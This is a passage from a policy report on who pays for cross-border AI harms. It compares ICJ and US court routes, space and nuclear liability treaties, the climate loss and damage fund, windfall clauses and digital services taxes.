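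They could do this because burning fossil fuels leaves records. An oil company's production figures show roughly how much carbon dioxide its products released. Governments have also had to report national emissions since joining the 1992 climate convention, and the court relied on this when it found that scientists can determine each state's contribution.

AI has no equivalent record and no unit of harm comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. A regulator could measure the computing power that went into each model, but a small model can write a scam message as well as a large one. Labs have logs of how people use their products, but these are mostly private and usually do not cover downloaded open-weight models.

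Even perfect records would not make the climate method work well for AI, because users can switch models. Suppose five labs each have a model that writes convincing scam messages, and fraudsters using them steal $10 million a year from people in an exposed country. If one lab withdrew its model, most of its fraudulent users would move to the other four, and losses might fall by only $200,000. The same would be true of each lab, so the method would assign the five labs a combined $1 million of the $10 million. Yet withdrawing all five models might prevent the entire $10 million in losses.

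Oil companies can make a similar objection, since drivers would have bought fuel from someone else if Chevron had not existed. Callahan and Mankin's calculation removes Chevron's emissions without replacing them. This is reasonable for measuring what Chevron's carbon did, but less so for predicting a world without Chevron. A researcher could likewise count the scams people wrote with each model and ignore whether they would have switched to another, but would need the labs' logs.

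Harm from a single AI incident can be easier to trace to its source than harm from carbon emissions. A good log can show which agent entered a bank's systems and what it changed, but nobody can identify whose carbon dioxide caused a particular death in a heatwave.

### Finding a court and enforcing its judgment

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and China does not give it. Either could still accept the court's authority for a single case, as Canada did with the Trail Smelter tribunal, but would have little reason to if it expected to lose.

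Barbados could avoid this problem by persuading the UN General Assembly to ask for an advisory opinion, which is how the climate opinion came about. An opinion on AI could not order anyone to pay the bank, but it could clarify the care that developer countries must take and would give exposed countries something to cite in negotiations.

Even a binding judgment can be hard to enforce. A state that wins can ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States and China each have a veto there. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the court's judgment in favour of Nicaragua. Albania owed Britain compensation under a 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case and did not reach a settlement until 1992. Many states obey the court, but a small country could not count on a superpower to do so in a dispute over the superpower's most valuable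 industry.

### Suing the developer at home

The bank can avoid most of these obstacles by suing the lab in California, where the lab has its offices and money. It would not have to prove that the United States did anything wrong. An American court can order the lab to hand over records before the trial, and can seize the lab's assets if it loses and refuses to pay. If the bank won in a Barbadian court instead, it would still need an American court to enforce the judgment. The lab could not rely on a liability limit in its terms of service, because the bank never agreed to them.

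American judges can decline a case that would be better heard in another country, and they give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of an American court. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, a federal judge in New York sent the victims' claims against the American company Union Carbide to India, where the company settled for $470 million in 1989. The bank would have a better argument for staying in California, since the engineers and logs that matter most would be there.

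It would also have to show that the lab was careless, unless the court applied strict liability. American courts often refuse to compensate financial losses that do not result from injury or property damage. The $4 million repair bill could qualify if the judge treated corrupted records as damaged property, but courts have disagreed on whether they are. Customers who could not make payments for three days would have weaker claims. The call centre would have no claim for losses caused by fair competition. The candidate would have a much stronger case against the forger than against the developer.

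A victim may know that one of several labs caused the harm but not which one. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where the claimant blamed her cancer on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy but could not identify the manufacturer. The court allowed her to claim from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This made sense because they had all sold the same drug. AI models have different safeguards, so dividing compensation by market share would make careful labs pay for harm caused by other labs' weaker safeguards.

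| Step | Barbados against the United States, over the hack | The bank against the lab | The call centre against the AI company | The candidate against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breached duty | Possible, if officials ignored a known danger | Likely, if the lab was careless | None | Unclear |
| Recognised loss | Doubtful under the 2001 articles, possible under the wider duty | Repairs probably, customers' losses probably not | No | Reputation yes, a lost election probably not |
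| Causal link | Must show that regulation would have prevented the hack | Provable with the lab's logs | Clear | Very hard to prove |
| Court | Only if the United States consents | California | California | California |
| Enforceable award | Depends on the United States | Yes | Nothing to enforce | Yes, in the unlikely event of a win |

### Satellites and nuclear reactors

States have agreed in advance who pays for accidents in a few dangerous industries. Under the 1972 space liability convention, the state that launches an object is absolutely liable for any damage it does on the ground, so the victim's government does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

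Canada used this rule after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over its territory in January 1978 and dropped radioactive debris on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canada spent about C$14 million finding and removing the debris and claimed C$6,041,174.70, according to the statement of claim in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). It left out costs it would have had anyway, such as the normal pay of the staff involved, and did not ask for interest, according to *After the Fall*, an article in McGill University's law journal. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without expressly admitting liability.

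Canada therefore recovered about half of its claim and a little over a fifth of its total costs, after more than three years. Recovering half of its repair bill would give the Barbadian bank $2 million. Canada's result was disappointing because it came under the strictest liability rule that states have accepted, in a case where the facts were hardly in dispute. The evidence of where the debris came from was also clearer than it is for AI agents. The Soviet Union had registered the launch with the UN, one of the fragments had Cyrillic writing on it, and Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs.

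Canada's Cosmos 954 claim offers a useful precedent on what counts as damage, because it was based on contamination and the cost of cleaning it up. Canada did not need to show that the debris had injured anyone. But as of 2005, this was the only case in which anyone had applied the convention's liability rules, according to LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*. The International Law Commission also found that states have accepted this kind of liability essentially only for space, so accepting it for AI would be a major concession by developer countries.

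Nuclear treaties make the operator of the reactor pay first. The two main ones are the Paris Convention of 1960, later supplemented by an agreement made in Brussels, and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Both make the operator strictly liable and direct all claims to it, so victims do not have to work out whether the operator or one of its suppliers was to blame. Victims normally claim in the country where the accident happened.

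Tran describes three layers of compensation under the Paris system. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the country with the reactor adds at least €500 million, and the member countries together add at least €300 million. At these minimums, a €1 billion accident would use up the operator's insurance and €300 million of the country's money. A €2 billion accident would exhaust all three layers and leave €500 million unpaid. The Vienna Convention lets each country set its own limits.

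Victims can claim under a liability treaty only if their own country and the country where the harm originated have both joined it. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the two international conventions on nuclear liability when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to the countries where the fallout landed. Until the late 1980s, a country that had joined one convention also had no claim against members of the other. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI treaty, victims elsewhere could not use it to claim for harm originating in that country.

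### What Tran proposes for AI

Tran's January 2026 paper examines whether arrangements like these could work for AI harms that cross borders, and concludes that no single model is enough. An effective system would probably need strict liability, shared compensation funds, rules that direct claims to particular firms, and agreements between countries to share the largest losses. Private insurers could cover the smaller and more predictable harms, and some already offer policies for chatbot mistakes.

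Directing claims to one firm would be harder for AI than for nuclear power, because a reactor has a single large operator with a fixed address. In Tran's example of a South-East Asian chatbot built on an American model, making only the local company liable could bankrupt it and leave its patients without compensation. Making only the American developer liable would require it to pay even when the local company had removed the model's safeguards. Germany and Austria raised a related objection during the drafting of the Paris Convention, arguing that making the operator pay for everything put efficiency ahead of justice. Such a rule also lets a negligent supplier escape liability.

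Requiring insurance could also hurt the countries it is meant to protect. If every AI company needed €700 million of cover, most companies in poor countries could not get it and might have to leave the market to large foreign companies. Tran therefore doubts that AI rules could simply copy the nuclear limits. Setting a high requirement for frontier developers and a much lower one for small companies would reduce this problem, but negotiators would then have to decide who counts as a frontier developer.

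Tran acknowledges that the paper leaves much unsettled. It is a conceptual comparison and does not propose a particular institution, partly because AI is changing quickly and rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding agreement hard to reach. It also does not estimate how much an AI fund would need or test its ideas on actual claims. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an "AI incident". Negotiators could start with break-ins by a lab's own AI agents, which are the easiest AI harm to measure and trace.

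## How the climate loss and damage fund works

Small island states have faced the same problems of proof and consent over climate change that Barbados would face over AI. After asking for compensation for three decades, they accepted a fund that pays without deciding who is at fault. By early December 2026, the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage had received pledges of a little over $800 million and requests for $2.8 billion, but had not yet made any grants.

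### From an insurance pool to a voluntary fund

In 1991, during the talks that led to the UN climate convention, Vanuatu proposed an international insurance pool on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States. Industrialised countries would have had to pay into the pool, and low-lying countries could have claimed from it for damage from rising seas. Half of each payer's share would have depended on its national income and half on its carbon dioxide emissions. The alliance adapted this formula from the Brussels agreement on nuclear accidents, which uses reactor capacity instead of emissions. Governments left the proposal out of the convention, which mentions insurance only as something to consider.

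At talks in Warsaw in 2013, governments set up a body to study loss and damage but gave it no money to pay for any. Article 8 of the 2015 Paris Agreement is devoted to loss and damage. At the insistence of the United States, governments stated in the decision accompanying the agreement that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

That exclusion stops countries from basing a claim on Article 8, but it doesn't affect claims under the rest of international law. Several Pacific states, including Nauru and Tuvalu, formally declared that they were giving up no rights under international law, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the general rules on state responsibility to climate change.

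Developing countries kept asking for money, and governments agreed to create a fund at the COP27 climate conference in Egypt in 2022. Pakistan, much of which had flooded that summer, was leading the developing countries' negotiating group. The European Union dropped its opposition late in the talks, and the United States followed. A year later, at COP28 in Dubai, governments approved the fund's rules and repeated that it did not involve liability or compensation. Even the fund's accounts, in FRLD's *Status of resources report of the Trustee* (2025), include a footnote preserving each country's position in future negotiations and its own reading of the climate treaties.

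### Who pays and who decides

Contributions are voluntary. In Dubai, governments urged developed countries to keep providing support and encouraged others to join them, but set no formula or minimum for contributions. According to *From Plans to Action* (Mwale, Gaulin and White, 2026), 27 contributors had made pledges as of 13 May 2026. The contributors include South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which the convention does not list among the countries that must provide climate finance.

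Rich countries insist that contributions to the fund remain voluntary. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) reports that in July 2026 their board members objected to a sentence "urging" new contributions and wanted "encouraging" instead, although governments had already used the stronger verb in Dubai. They lost that argument but blocked a pledging conference for 2026. Board members from developing countries maintain that the convention and the Paris Agreement legally oblige rich countries to pay.

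The United States had pledged $17.5 million, about 2 per cent of the total. In March 2025 the Trump administration withdrew from the board. The fund could do nothing about it, because contributions are voluntary and countries can stop giving without breaking any rule.

The board has 26 seats, 12 for developed countries and 14 for developing ones. It tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a decision needs four-fifths of the votes cast, so any six members can block it if everyone votes. The Philippines hosts the board. The World Bank hosts the secretariat and, as interim trustee, holds the money.

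The World Bank's role in the fund has led to disputes and delays. Under its agreement with the fund, organisations that receive money must have standards equivalent to those of the big development banks, and the World Bank must be satisfied with how the board checks this. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage fund board meeting reveals friction over World Bank role*, describes how the resulting dispute about who could sign agreements in July held up even the fund's smallest programme, which offers countries up to $250,000 each to help them prepare applications. Governments had chosen the World Bank because they expected its existing systems to make the fund quicker to set up, but ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026) attributes much of the delay to those systems.

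### What a country can apply for

The fund covers economic and non-economic losses from both sudden disasters and slow changes such as rising seas, according to UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. A bridge destroyed by a storm could qualify, and so could a cemetery that the sea is gradually flooding. The loss has to be associated with climate change, but the country does not have to show whose emissions caused it, which is the hardest part of a legal claim.

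Governments ask the fund to cover the cost of projects they propose, such as rebuilding homes on higher ground. The fund does not calculate a country's losses and pay that amount. The first call for requests ran from 15 December 2025 to 15 June 2026. It offered a total of $250 million in grants of $5 million to $20 million, with at least half reserved for small island states and the least developed countries, according to a UNFCCC presentation. Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund* reported that rich countries' board members had cut the total from about $300 million. Even then, the board agreed only after one member threatened to lock the others in the room, according to Devex's *Inside the Loss and Damage Fund's first year and what comes next*.

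According to a COP30 text from UNFCCC (2025), all developing countries can apply to the fund, and a government can ask for the money to go directly into its budget instead of through a UN agency or development bank. As a developing country, Barbados qualifies, although donors who rank countries by income would pass it over.

The secretariat checks each request and sends it to the board, which decides whether to approve it. SLYCAN Trust's *Key Outcomes of the 8th meeting of the Board of the Fund* (2026) counted only ten requests, worth $165.9 million, by 3 April. By 29 June there were 176, worth $2.8 billion, an average of $15.9 million each. In July the board added $92 million to the original $250 million. The new total of $342 million would pay for about 21 requests of average size, or one in eight.

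The board asked the secretariat to pick a first group of projects that would test different ways of responding to losses and delivering the money. That makes sense for a pilot, but a country with a large loss and an ordinary project could wait longer than one with a smaller loss and an unusual project. Belize's board member objected to making countries compete for a place in the queue.

### Money promised, received and paid out

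Developing countries needed about $395 billion in 2025 for economic damage alone, according to an estimate their board members cited in Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap*. The table compares the fund's money with that figure.

| | Amount | For every $1,000 of estimated need |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated need, 2025 | $395bn | $1,000 |
| Requests, 29 June 2026 | $2.8bn | $7.09 |
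| Pledges, 13 May 2026 | $822m | $2.08 |
| Money received, 7 July 2026 | $474m | $1.20 |
| Set aside for the first call, July 2026 | $342m | $0.87 |
| Grants paid, early December 2026 | $0 | $0 |

Estimates of need depend heavily on what they include. But even if this one were ten times too high, the pledges would cover only about 2 per cent of one year's losses.

Much of the pledged money has yet to arrive. As of July, contributors had not signed agreements for $197 million and had agreed to pay another $128 million over several years, some of it as late as 2028. The money received includes about $27 million in promissory notes, written promises to pay on request. South Africa's board member, Richard Sherman, warned against spending money the fund does not yet have. Palmuu interprets this as a reference to Britain, which had halved its pledge to another climate fund earlier in the year.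 France's member replied that the notes are unconditional and that treating them as cash is standard practice.

The board was supposed to approve its first grants in July 2026. The secretariat had four requests ready, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, totalling $77.4 million. But the board did not consider them, and it moved its October meeting to 15–18 December to give the secretariat time to review more requests. According to Hong, members from developed countries had wanted to wait until the meeting after that.

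A flood in part of Nepal on 26 August killed more than 1,400 people, left over 5,000 missing and caused an estimated $2.69 billion in losses, according to Prokerala's *Loss and Damage Fund approves US$20 million for Nepal's flood-hit communities* (2026). Two Nepali ministers wrote to the fund on 31 August. On 22 October, at its first extraordinary meeting, the board set aside $20 million for Nepal, the first money it had earmarked for any country, according to Jamaica Observer's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million aid for Nepal* (2026).

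Nepal's environment ministry announced that the fund had approved the money, but CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026) noted that it still needed final approval. The US$20 million grant would cover about 0.4 per cent of the $4.71 billion that Nepal needs for recovery and reconstruction. Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026) welcomed the grant as a historic first step and called for a permanent system for emergencies. The fund took 52 days to set the money aside, which is quick by its standards but too slow to help with rescue.

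The following month developing countries tried to get such a system at COP31 in Antalya. The talks collapsed, which Guterres deplored in Bridgetown, but they did produce a decision on the fund. An early draft of the decision would have had the board prioritize rapid payments and consider triggers that release money after an extreme event. The European Union called this micromanagement. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that, in the final text, governments only encouraged the board to learn from its response to Nepal. They also dropped a line about the importance of adequate and predictable resources.

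The fund's next money should come from a replenishment, a scheduled round in which governments make new pledges. It will start in 2027 at the earliest, and the board is due to discuss a timetable at its December meeting. The July decisions left $96.5 million for new commitments, and setting aside money for Nepal reduced that to about $75 million, not counting anything contributors have paid in since. The board's co-chairs have warned that the fund could run out by the end of 2027. Schalatek (2026), in *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage*, fears that it could remain "a largely empty shell" even if it develops good policies.

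### Whether giving up liability was worth it

Rich countries would not have joined a fund that required them to accept liability. John Kerry, then the US climate envoy, told Congress in 2023 that the United States would not pay climate reparations under any circumstances. Developing countries stopped insisting on liability in exchange for a fund, but the deal did not give them a set amount of money or a formula for calculating one. Contributors have no obligation to pay, so they cannot fall behind on payments.

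Defenders of the bargain can point out that the fund exists, while the insurance pool proposed in 1991 had a formula but was never created. Developing countries hold most of the seats on the fund's board, and governments can receive money from it directly. Contributors could give far more next year without negotiating a new treaty. Tasneem Essop of Climate Action Network International, which campaigns for the fund to have more money, still calls its creation "a major political achievement". Countries also kept their other legal rights, so they gave up less than the wording suggests.

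Critics object that four years after COP27 no flooded village has received anything. Civil society groups told the July board meeting that rich countries owe a climate debt, and one speaker described the board as managing scraps. In the critics' view, accepting voluntary payments let rich countries take credit for generosity while paying little.

The critics are right about the results so far, but the missing admission of fault cannot fully explain them. The Green Climate Fund, which pays for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, is also voluntary and admits no fault, yet governments pledged about $10 billion to it in its first round in 2014. Aid budgets were healthier then, and voters may be more willing to fund a solar farm than a payment for damage that looks like reparations. The ozone treaty's fund, which charges rich countries according to a fixed scale, has had more money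 relative to its task. Giving up liability was probably necessary to get rich countries to join. If there was a mistake, it was giving up liability without getting a scale of payments in exchange, though rich countries might not have agreed to one.

### What an AI fund could copy

The most useful rule to copy is that a country need not trace its loss to a particular polluter. A fund could help an election authority deal with a rumour even if nobody ever finds out which model wrote it. The same rule would work badly in the case of the hacked bank. If investigators know which lab's agent broke in, paying the bank from a common fund would let that lab pass its bill to everyone else, unless the fund could recover the money from the lab.

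An AI fund could also copy the climate fund's practice of paying for projects instead of pricing losses. Nobody can put a dollar value on a voter's lost trust, but the fund could pay for a team that checks suspicious recordings. A country that lost jobs could ask for the cost of a retraining programme. It would still have to show that AI contributed to the losses, which is harder than linking a flood to climate change. Without a stricter definition of loss, governments could present almost any unemployment as AI damage.

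The climate fund's grants, which range from $5 million to $20 million, would not suit AI harms. The minimum is more than the bank's $4 million repair bill, and the maximum is about 2 per cent of the $0.9 billion net loss calculated earlier for an outsourcing country in the middle case. An AI fund would need a quick procedure for small, well-documented losses and a much higher limit for national losses.

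An AI fund that used the climate fund's list of eligible countries would be open to China, even though its firms build frontier AI, but closed to Luxembourg, despite its high exposure score. It would make more sense to exclude countries that develop frontier AI and then give priority to those least able to cope with their losses.

The climate fund's reliance on voluntary contributions from governments is the feature least worth copying. The United States had pledged 2 per cent of the fund's money when it left the board, but losing its cooperation would hurt an AI fund more because most frontier developers are based there. Voluntary contributions might also fall short. Guterres's proposed fund for AI capacity aims to raise $3 billion, more than three times what governments have pledged for loss and damage since 2023. An AI fund would not have to depend entirely on governments, however, because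 a few identifiable firms earn much of the revenue from AI and could pay directly.

A board with seats for both payers and recipients could work for an AI fund, as could payments straight into a government's budget. Before inviting applications, the fund's designers should decide who signs the agreements and whose financial standards apply. The climate fund left these questions unsettled and had 176 requests waiting while its board and trustee disagreed.

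Exposed countries would give up more than the small islands did if they copied the exclusion of liability in full. The islands gave up a weak claim in 2015, because they had little chance of winning compensation from a large emitter. But a bank that can prove a lab's AI agent corrupted its records has a reasonable case in a Californian court. Exposed countries could keep the right to sue over break-ins and accept a fund that admits no fault for job losses and misinformation, since they would struggle to win those cases anyway.

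## Collecting money from AI firms through windfall clauses, levies and taxes

AI firms could pay into a fund for exposed countries by signing windfall clauses, which commit them to giving away part of any enormous future profits. Governments could also raise money for the fund by taxing the firms' profits or sales, or by charging a levy on AI use or computing power. None of these would bring exposed countries much money yet. Based on its current accounts, Anthropic would owe nothing under a windfall clause, and Kenya raises only about $12 million a year from taxing foreign digital firms.

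### How the windfall clause works

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed the clause for a future in which AI does much of the world's work and a few firms receive most of the income. A firm would sign voluntarily while profits on that scale were still unlikely, and the contract would bind it if it earned them. It would sign with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the public good.

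What a firm owes depends on its annual profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the total value of goods and services that the world produces in a year. A profit of $1 trillion would be extraordinary today, but less so if AI had made the world economy ten times larger, and this measure adjusts for that. The illustrative rates work like income tax brackets. A firm would give away:

- nothing on profit up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product
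- 1 per cent of profit between 0.1 and 1 per cent
- 20 per cent of profit between 1 and 10 per cent
- 50 per cent of profit above 10 per cent.

A firm whose profit equalled 2 per cent of gross world product would pay 1 per cent on the 0.9 points in the second bracket and 20 per cent on the 1 point in the third:

(0.01 × 0.9%) + (0.20 × 1%) = 0.209% of gross world product

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026, so the firm would have made a profit of about $2.5 trillion and would owe $264 billion, or about a tenth of that profit.

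| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit in 2026 | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $126bn | $0 | 0% |
| 1% | $1.26tn | $11bn | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.53tn | $264bn | 10% |
| 10% | $12.6tn | $2.28tn | 18% |

The payments on profits below 1 per cent of gross world product are deliberately small. They let the firm practise paying and the distributor practise handing out the money before large sums are involved. They also make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

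O'Keefe and colleagues left open who should receive the money. The distributor could give every country the same amount, give every person the same amount, or help poorer countries first. If every person got an equal share of the $264 billion, Barbados would receive about $9 million, or $32 per resident. A shorter version of the proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), calls for particular attention to the downsides of the AI that earned the profit. A distributor could therefore compensate countries for their losses, but without a stricter contract it could also spend all the money on something unrelated to AI, such as malaria research.

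An older windfall shows why it matters who receives the money. O'Keefe and colleagues recount that the Belgian company Union Minière made so much from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money, to be spent on social welfare in the colony. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits, and the Congolese had no say. To prevent something similar, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting the public elect some of the people who spend the windfall, or giving individuals the right to challenge their decisions in court.

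### Whether a company may sign

Company directors have to act in their company's interests, so a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars looks legally doubtful. O'Keefe and colleagues examined this mainly under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there usually defer to directors' judgement, but a donation has to be reasonable in size. As a guide, the courts look at the federal tax code, which lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of taxable income. A payment of 18 per cent of profit would exceed that limit.

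O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to share options. When Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, nobody knew what they would be worth. They later brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay from a company that investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year.

In one example of a windfall clause, a firm in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. The expected cost, discounted at 10 per cent a year, is about $649 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million in cash that year, so the promise would be large but not unrealistic.

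This argument gets weaker as powerful AI gets closer. If the same payments began five years after signing instead of 41, the same method would give an expected cost of about $29 billion, even with the chance still at 1 per cent. A board would find that much harder to defend as a reasonable gift. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive, because a firm that already expects a windfall has more to lose by signing.

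Directors would also need a reason to sign a windfall clause. Signing might earn a firm goodwill, help it hire researchers who support such commitments, and lower the risk that a government would seize its assets or tax them heavily. Lowering that risk is probably the most persuasive reason for a company that expects to become very rich. Chinese company law goes further than Delaware's in encouraging firms to bear social responsibilities, but nobody can enforce that provision. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their reading of Chinese law as preliminary.

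### What firms would owe on their current accounts

World output was $118.2 trillion in 2025, according to the IMF, so the lowest threshold for that year was a profit of about $118 billion. For 2026 it is about $126 billion.

Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue and an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so it would owe nothing. Even if it had no costs, four such quarters would bring a profit of $68 billion, a little over half the threshold.

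In 2020 Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm whose estimated profits passed the clause's lowest threshold, 0.1 per cent of gross world product. Apple, then the most profitable technology company, had earned about 0.06 per cent in 2018. At least one technology company has now passed the threshold, which is $118 billion. The clause counts profit before tax, but NVIDIA, which designs many of the chips that train and run frontier AI, passed it even after tax, with operating income of $130.4 billion and net income of $120.1 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2026.

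NVIDIA would still have owed only roughly $120 million, assuming its profit before tax was close to its operating income, because about $12 billion of that profit fell in the 1 per cent bracket. In the next two quarters, NVIDIA earned $117 billion in operating income. A full year at that pace would bring the payment to about $1.1 billion, a little over a third of the $3 billion fund that Guterres has proposed for AI capacity.

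The windfall clause might not cover NVIDIA. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote it for firms that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall, whereas NVIDIA earns its money by selling chips to such firms. If only the labs signed, much of their revenue could go to chip suppliers and data centre owners, and nobody would owe anything on that money.

### Whether the promise would hold

If a firm refused to pay, the distributor could sue it for the debt. American courts do not normally enforce a bare promise to make a gift, so the distributor would need to have given something in return or relied on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring the firm to pay the distributor's legal fees and to give the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. They also concede that a firm this rich might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, which no contract can prevent.

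The two parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, so a firm that had chosen a friendly distributor could ask to be released from its obligations. Exposed countries would not be parties, so they probably could not object unless the contract gave them that right. They would be safer if several of them signed it alongside the distributor.

Moving profits to affiliated companies is easier to prevent. Multinational firms often lower their taxes by booking profits in a subsidiary in a low-tax country. A windfall clause could bind the parent company and count the profits of the whole group, wherever it earned them. The firm also could not avoid paying by distributing its money as dividends first, because the law requires companies to allow for their debts before paying shareholders.

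A firm might also sell its AI to a company that had not signed the clause. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and shareholders would keep a third of that, or $1 trillion, after the clause. A rival offers $2 trillion, which is more than the shareholders would keep, but the sale price counts as the firm's profit, so the clause would apply to it too. If they again kept a third, they would have only $667 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the firm should refuse any offer below $3 trillion.

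This reasoning works only if the buyer and seller already know what the AI is worth. A firm that sold a promising model early for $100 billion would stay below the lowest threshold and owe nothing, even if the buyer later made trillions from it. A clause also does not bind the companies that a firm's staff leave to start or join. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and a clause that OpenAI had signed would not have covered their new company.

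A firm can also keep its profits down by spending. When a lab rents computers to train its next model, the rent counts as a cost, so a lab that keeps expanding may report losses for years while its shares become very valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing the payment on a firm's stock market value instead of its profits. Managers would struggle to lower that value without angering shareholders, but the firm could owe money in a year when it made no profit.

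OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits is the closest thing to a real test of a windfall clause. When it set up a for-profit company in 2019, OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. Anything above that would go to OpenAI's non-profit parent. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary, uncapped shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rose far enough.

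The OpenAI foundation's shares already have value, whereas the old cap on investors' returns would have produced nothing for it until investors had made a hundredfold return. But the public has lost the protection the cap gave in the extreme case. If a $10 million investment grew to $5 billion, $4 billion would have gone to the non-profit under the old rule, and now the investor keeps it all. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before allowing the reorganisation. No country exposed to AI harms had any part in it, although OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity. A windfall clause with an independent distributor would be harder to undo, because the firm and its investors could not rewrite it by themselves.

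### The objection that the clause acts too late

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* that a windfall clause takes effect only after AI has made wealth extremely concentrated. By then the firm may be powerful enough to overturn or ignore its promise. They also doubt that governments would let a private company get so large. The revenue of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, peaked at about 0.4 per cent of world output in the 1970s, and the United States broke it up. A firm whose profits alone equalled 1 per cent of world output would be far bigger. Huang and Manning would rather spread the means of earning money from AI early, for example by sharing computing power and making models work in more languages before release.

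They understate how much the windfall clause would collect from a firm whose profits equal a tenth of gross world product. They put the payment at less than 2 per cent of profits, but it would be about 18 per cent of profits, or 1.8 per cent of gross world product. Their point about timing does not depend on this figure.

O'Keefe and colleagues would reply that they designed the clause for one unlikely future and support other measures for other futures. They also expect some benefits as soon as a firm signs. People who expect a share of the windfall may worry less about AI, and it is easier to agree on how to divide the money before anyone has it. Huang and Manning accept that redistribution may still be necessary.

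If governments broke up the firm, the clause would raise much less money. A single firm with a profit of 2 per cent of gross world product would owe $264 billion. Five firms that each earned a fifth of that would stay in the 1 per cent bracket and owe about $19 billion between them. The same would happen if five labs competed with each other. Negotiators could fix this by adding up the profits of all the firms that sign and applying the brackets to the total, though each firm would then owe more when its rivals did well.

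The objection about timing is very strong for exposed countries. The Philippine outsourcing industry cut its targets for 2028 while Anthropic was losing money. A call centre can close, and its staff can spend years out of work, before any lab earns 0.1 per cent of gross world product. Lower thresholds would help, but labs would be less willing to sign a clause if they expected to have to pay.

### How a country can tax a firm that has no office there

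Many tax treaties stop a country from taxing a foreign company's profits unless the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory. The rule dates from the 1920s, when a company could do little business in a country without one. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Facebook, which has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there.

A government can get round this by taxing sales. A digital services tax is a percentage of the revenue a firm earns from customers or users in the country, whatever its profit. The firm registers with the tax authority, uses billing addresses or payment cards to work out its local revenue, and pays the percentage. If it refuses, the government can order local businesses to withhold the tax from their payments to the firm.

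Kenya introduced a digital services tax in 2021, at 1.5 per cent of sales, for foreign firms such as streaming services and ride-hailing apps. It raised $5 million in 2024. That December, Kenya replaced it with a 30 per cent tax on foreign digital firms' assumed profits, set at 10 per cent of their Kenyan sales, so the tax comes to 3 per cent of sales. The two taxes together raised $12 million in the latest fiscal year for which Human Rights Watch gives a figure. At rates between 1.5 and 3 per cent, Kenya was therefore taxing sales of only $400 million to $800 million. Kenyans expect their digital economy to contribute $5 billion to GDP by 2028, though that includes local firms.

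With a 3 per cent tax on sales, Kenya would collect $9,000 a year from the American AI firm whose $300,000-a-year service replaced the Nairobi bank's clerks, even if the firm was making a loss. But the firm might raise its price by $9,000, so that the bank paid the tax instead. The tax would also take a larger share of profit from firms with lower margins. A firm with a 50 per cent profit margin would lose 6 per cent of its profit, while one with a 5 per cent margin would lose 60 per cent.

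Digital services taxes raise the most money where people buy the most AI, which can be far from where people lose their jobs. A tax like Kenya's would not have helped the Bridgetown call centre. A Canadian insurer buys the AI service that replaced the centre, and the callers are Canadian, so Canada, not Barbados, could tax the sale. The Philippines has the same problem whenever a client in Chicago automates its calls.

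### American retaliation

The United States treats digital services taxes as discrimination because most of the firms that pay them are American. On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened an immediate 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax on American companies, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). More than a dozen countries already had one. Trump said the tariff would override existing trade deals. In July he announced an investigation into the European Union's trade practices over its fines on American technology firms, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026).

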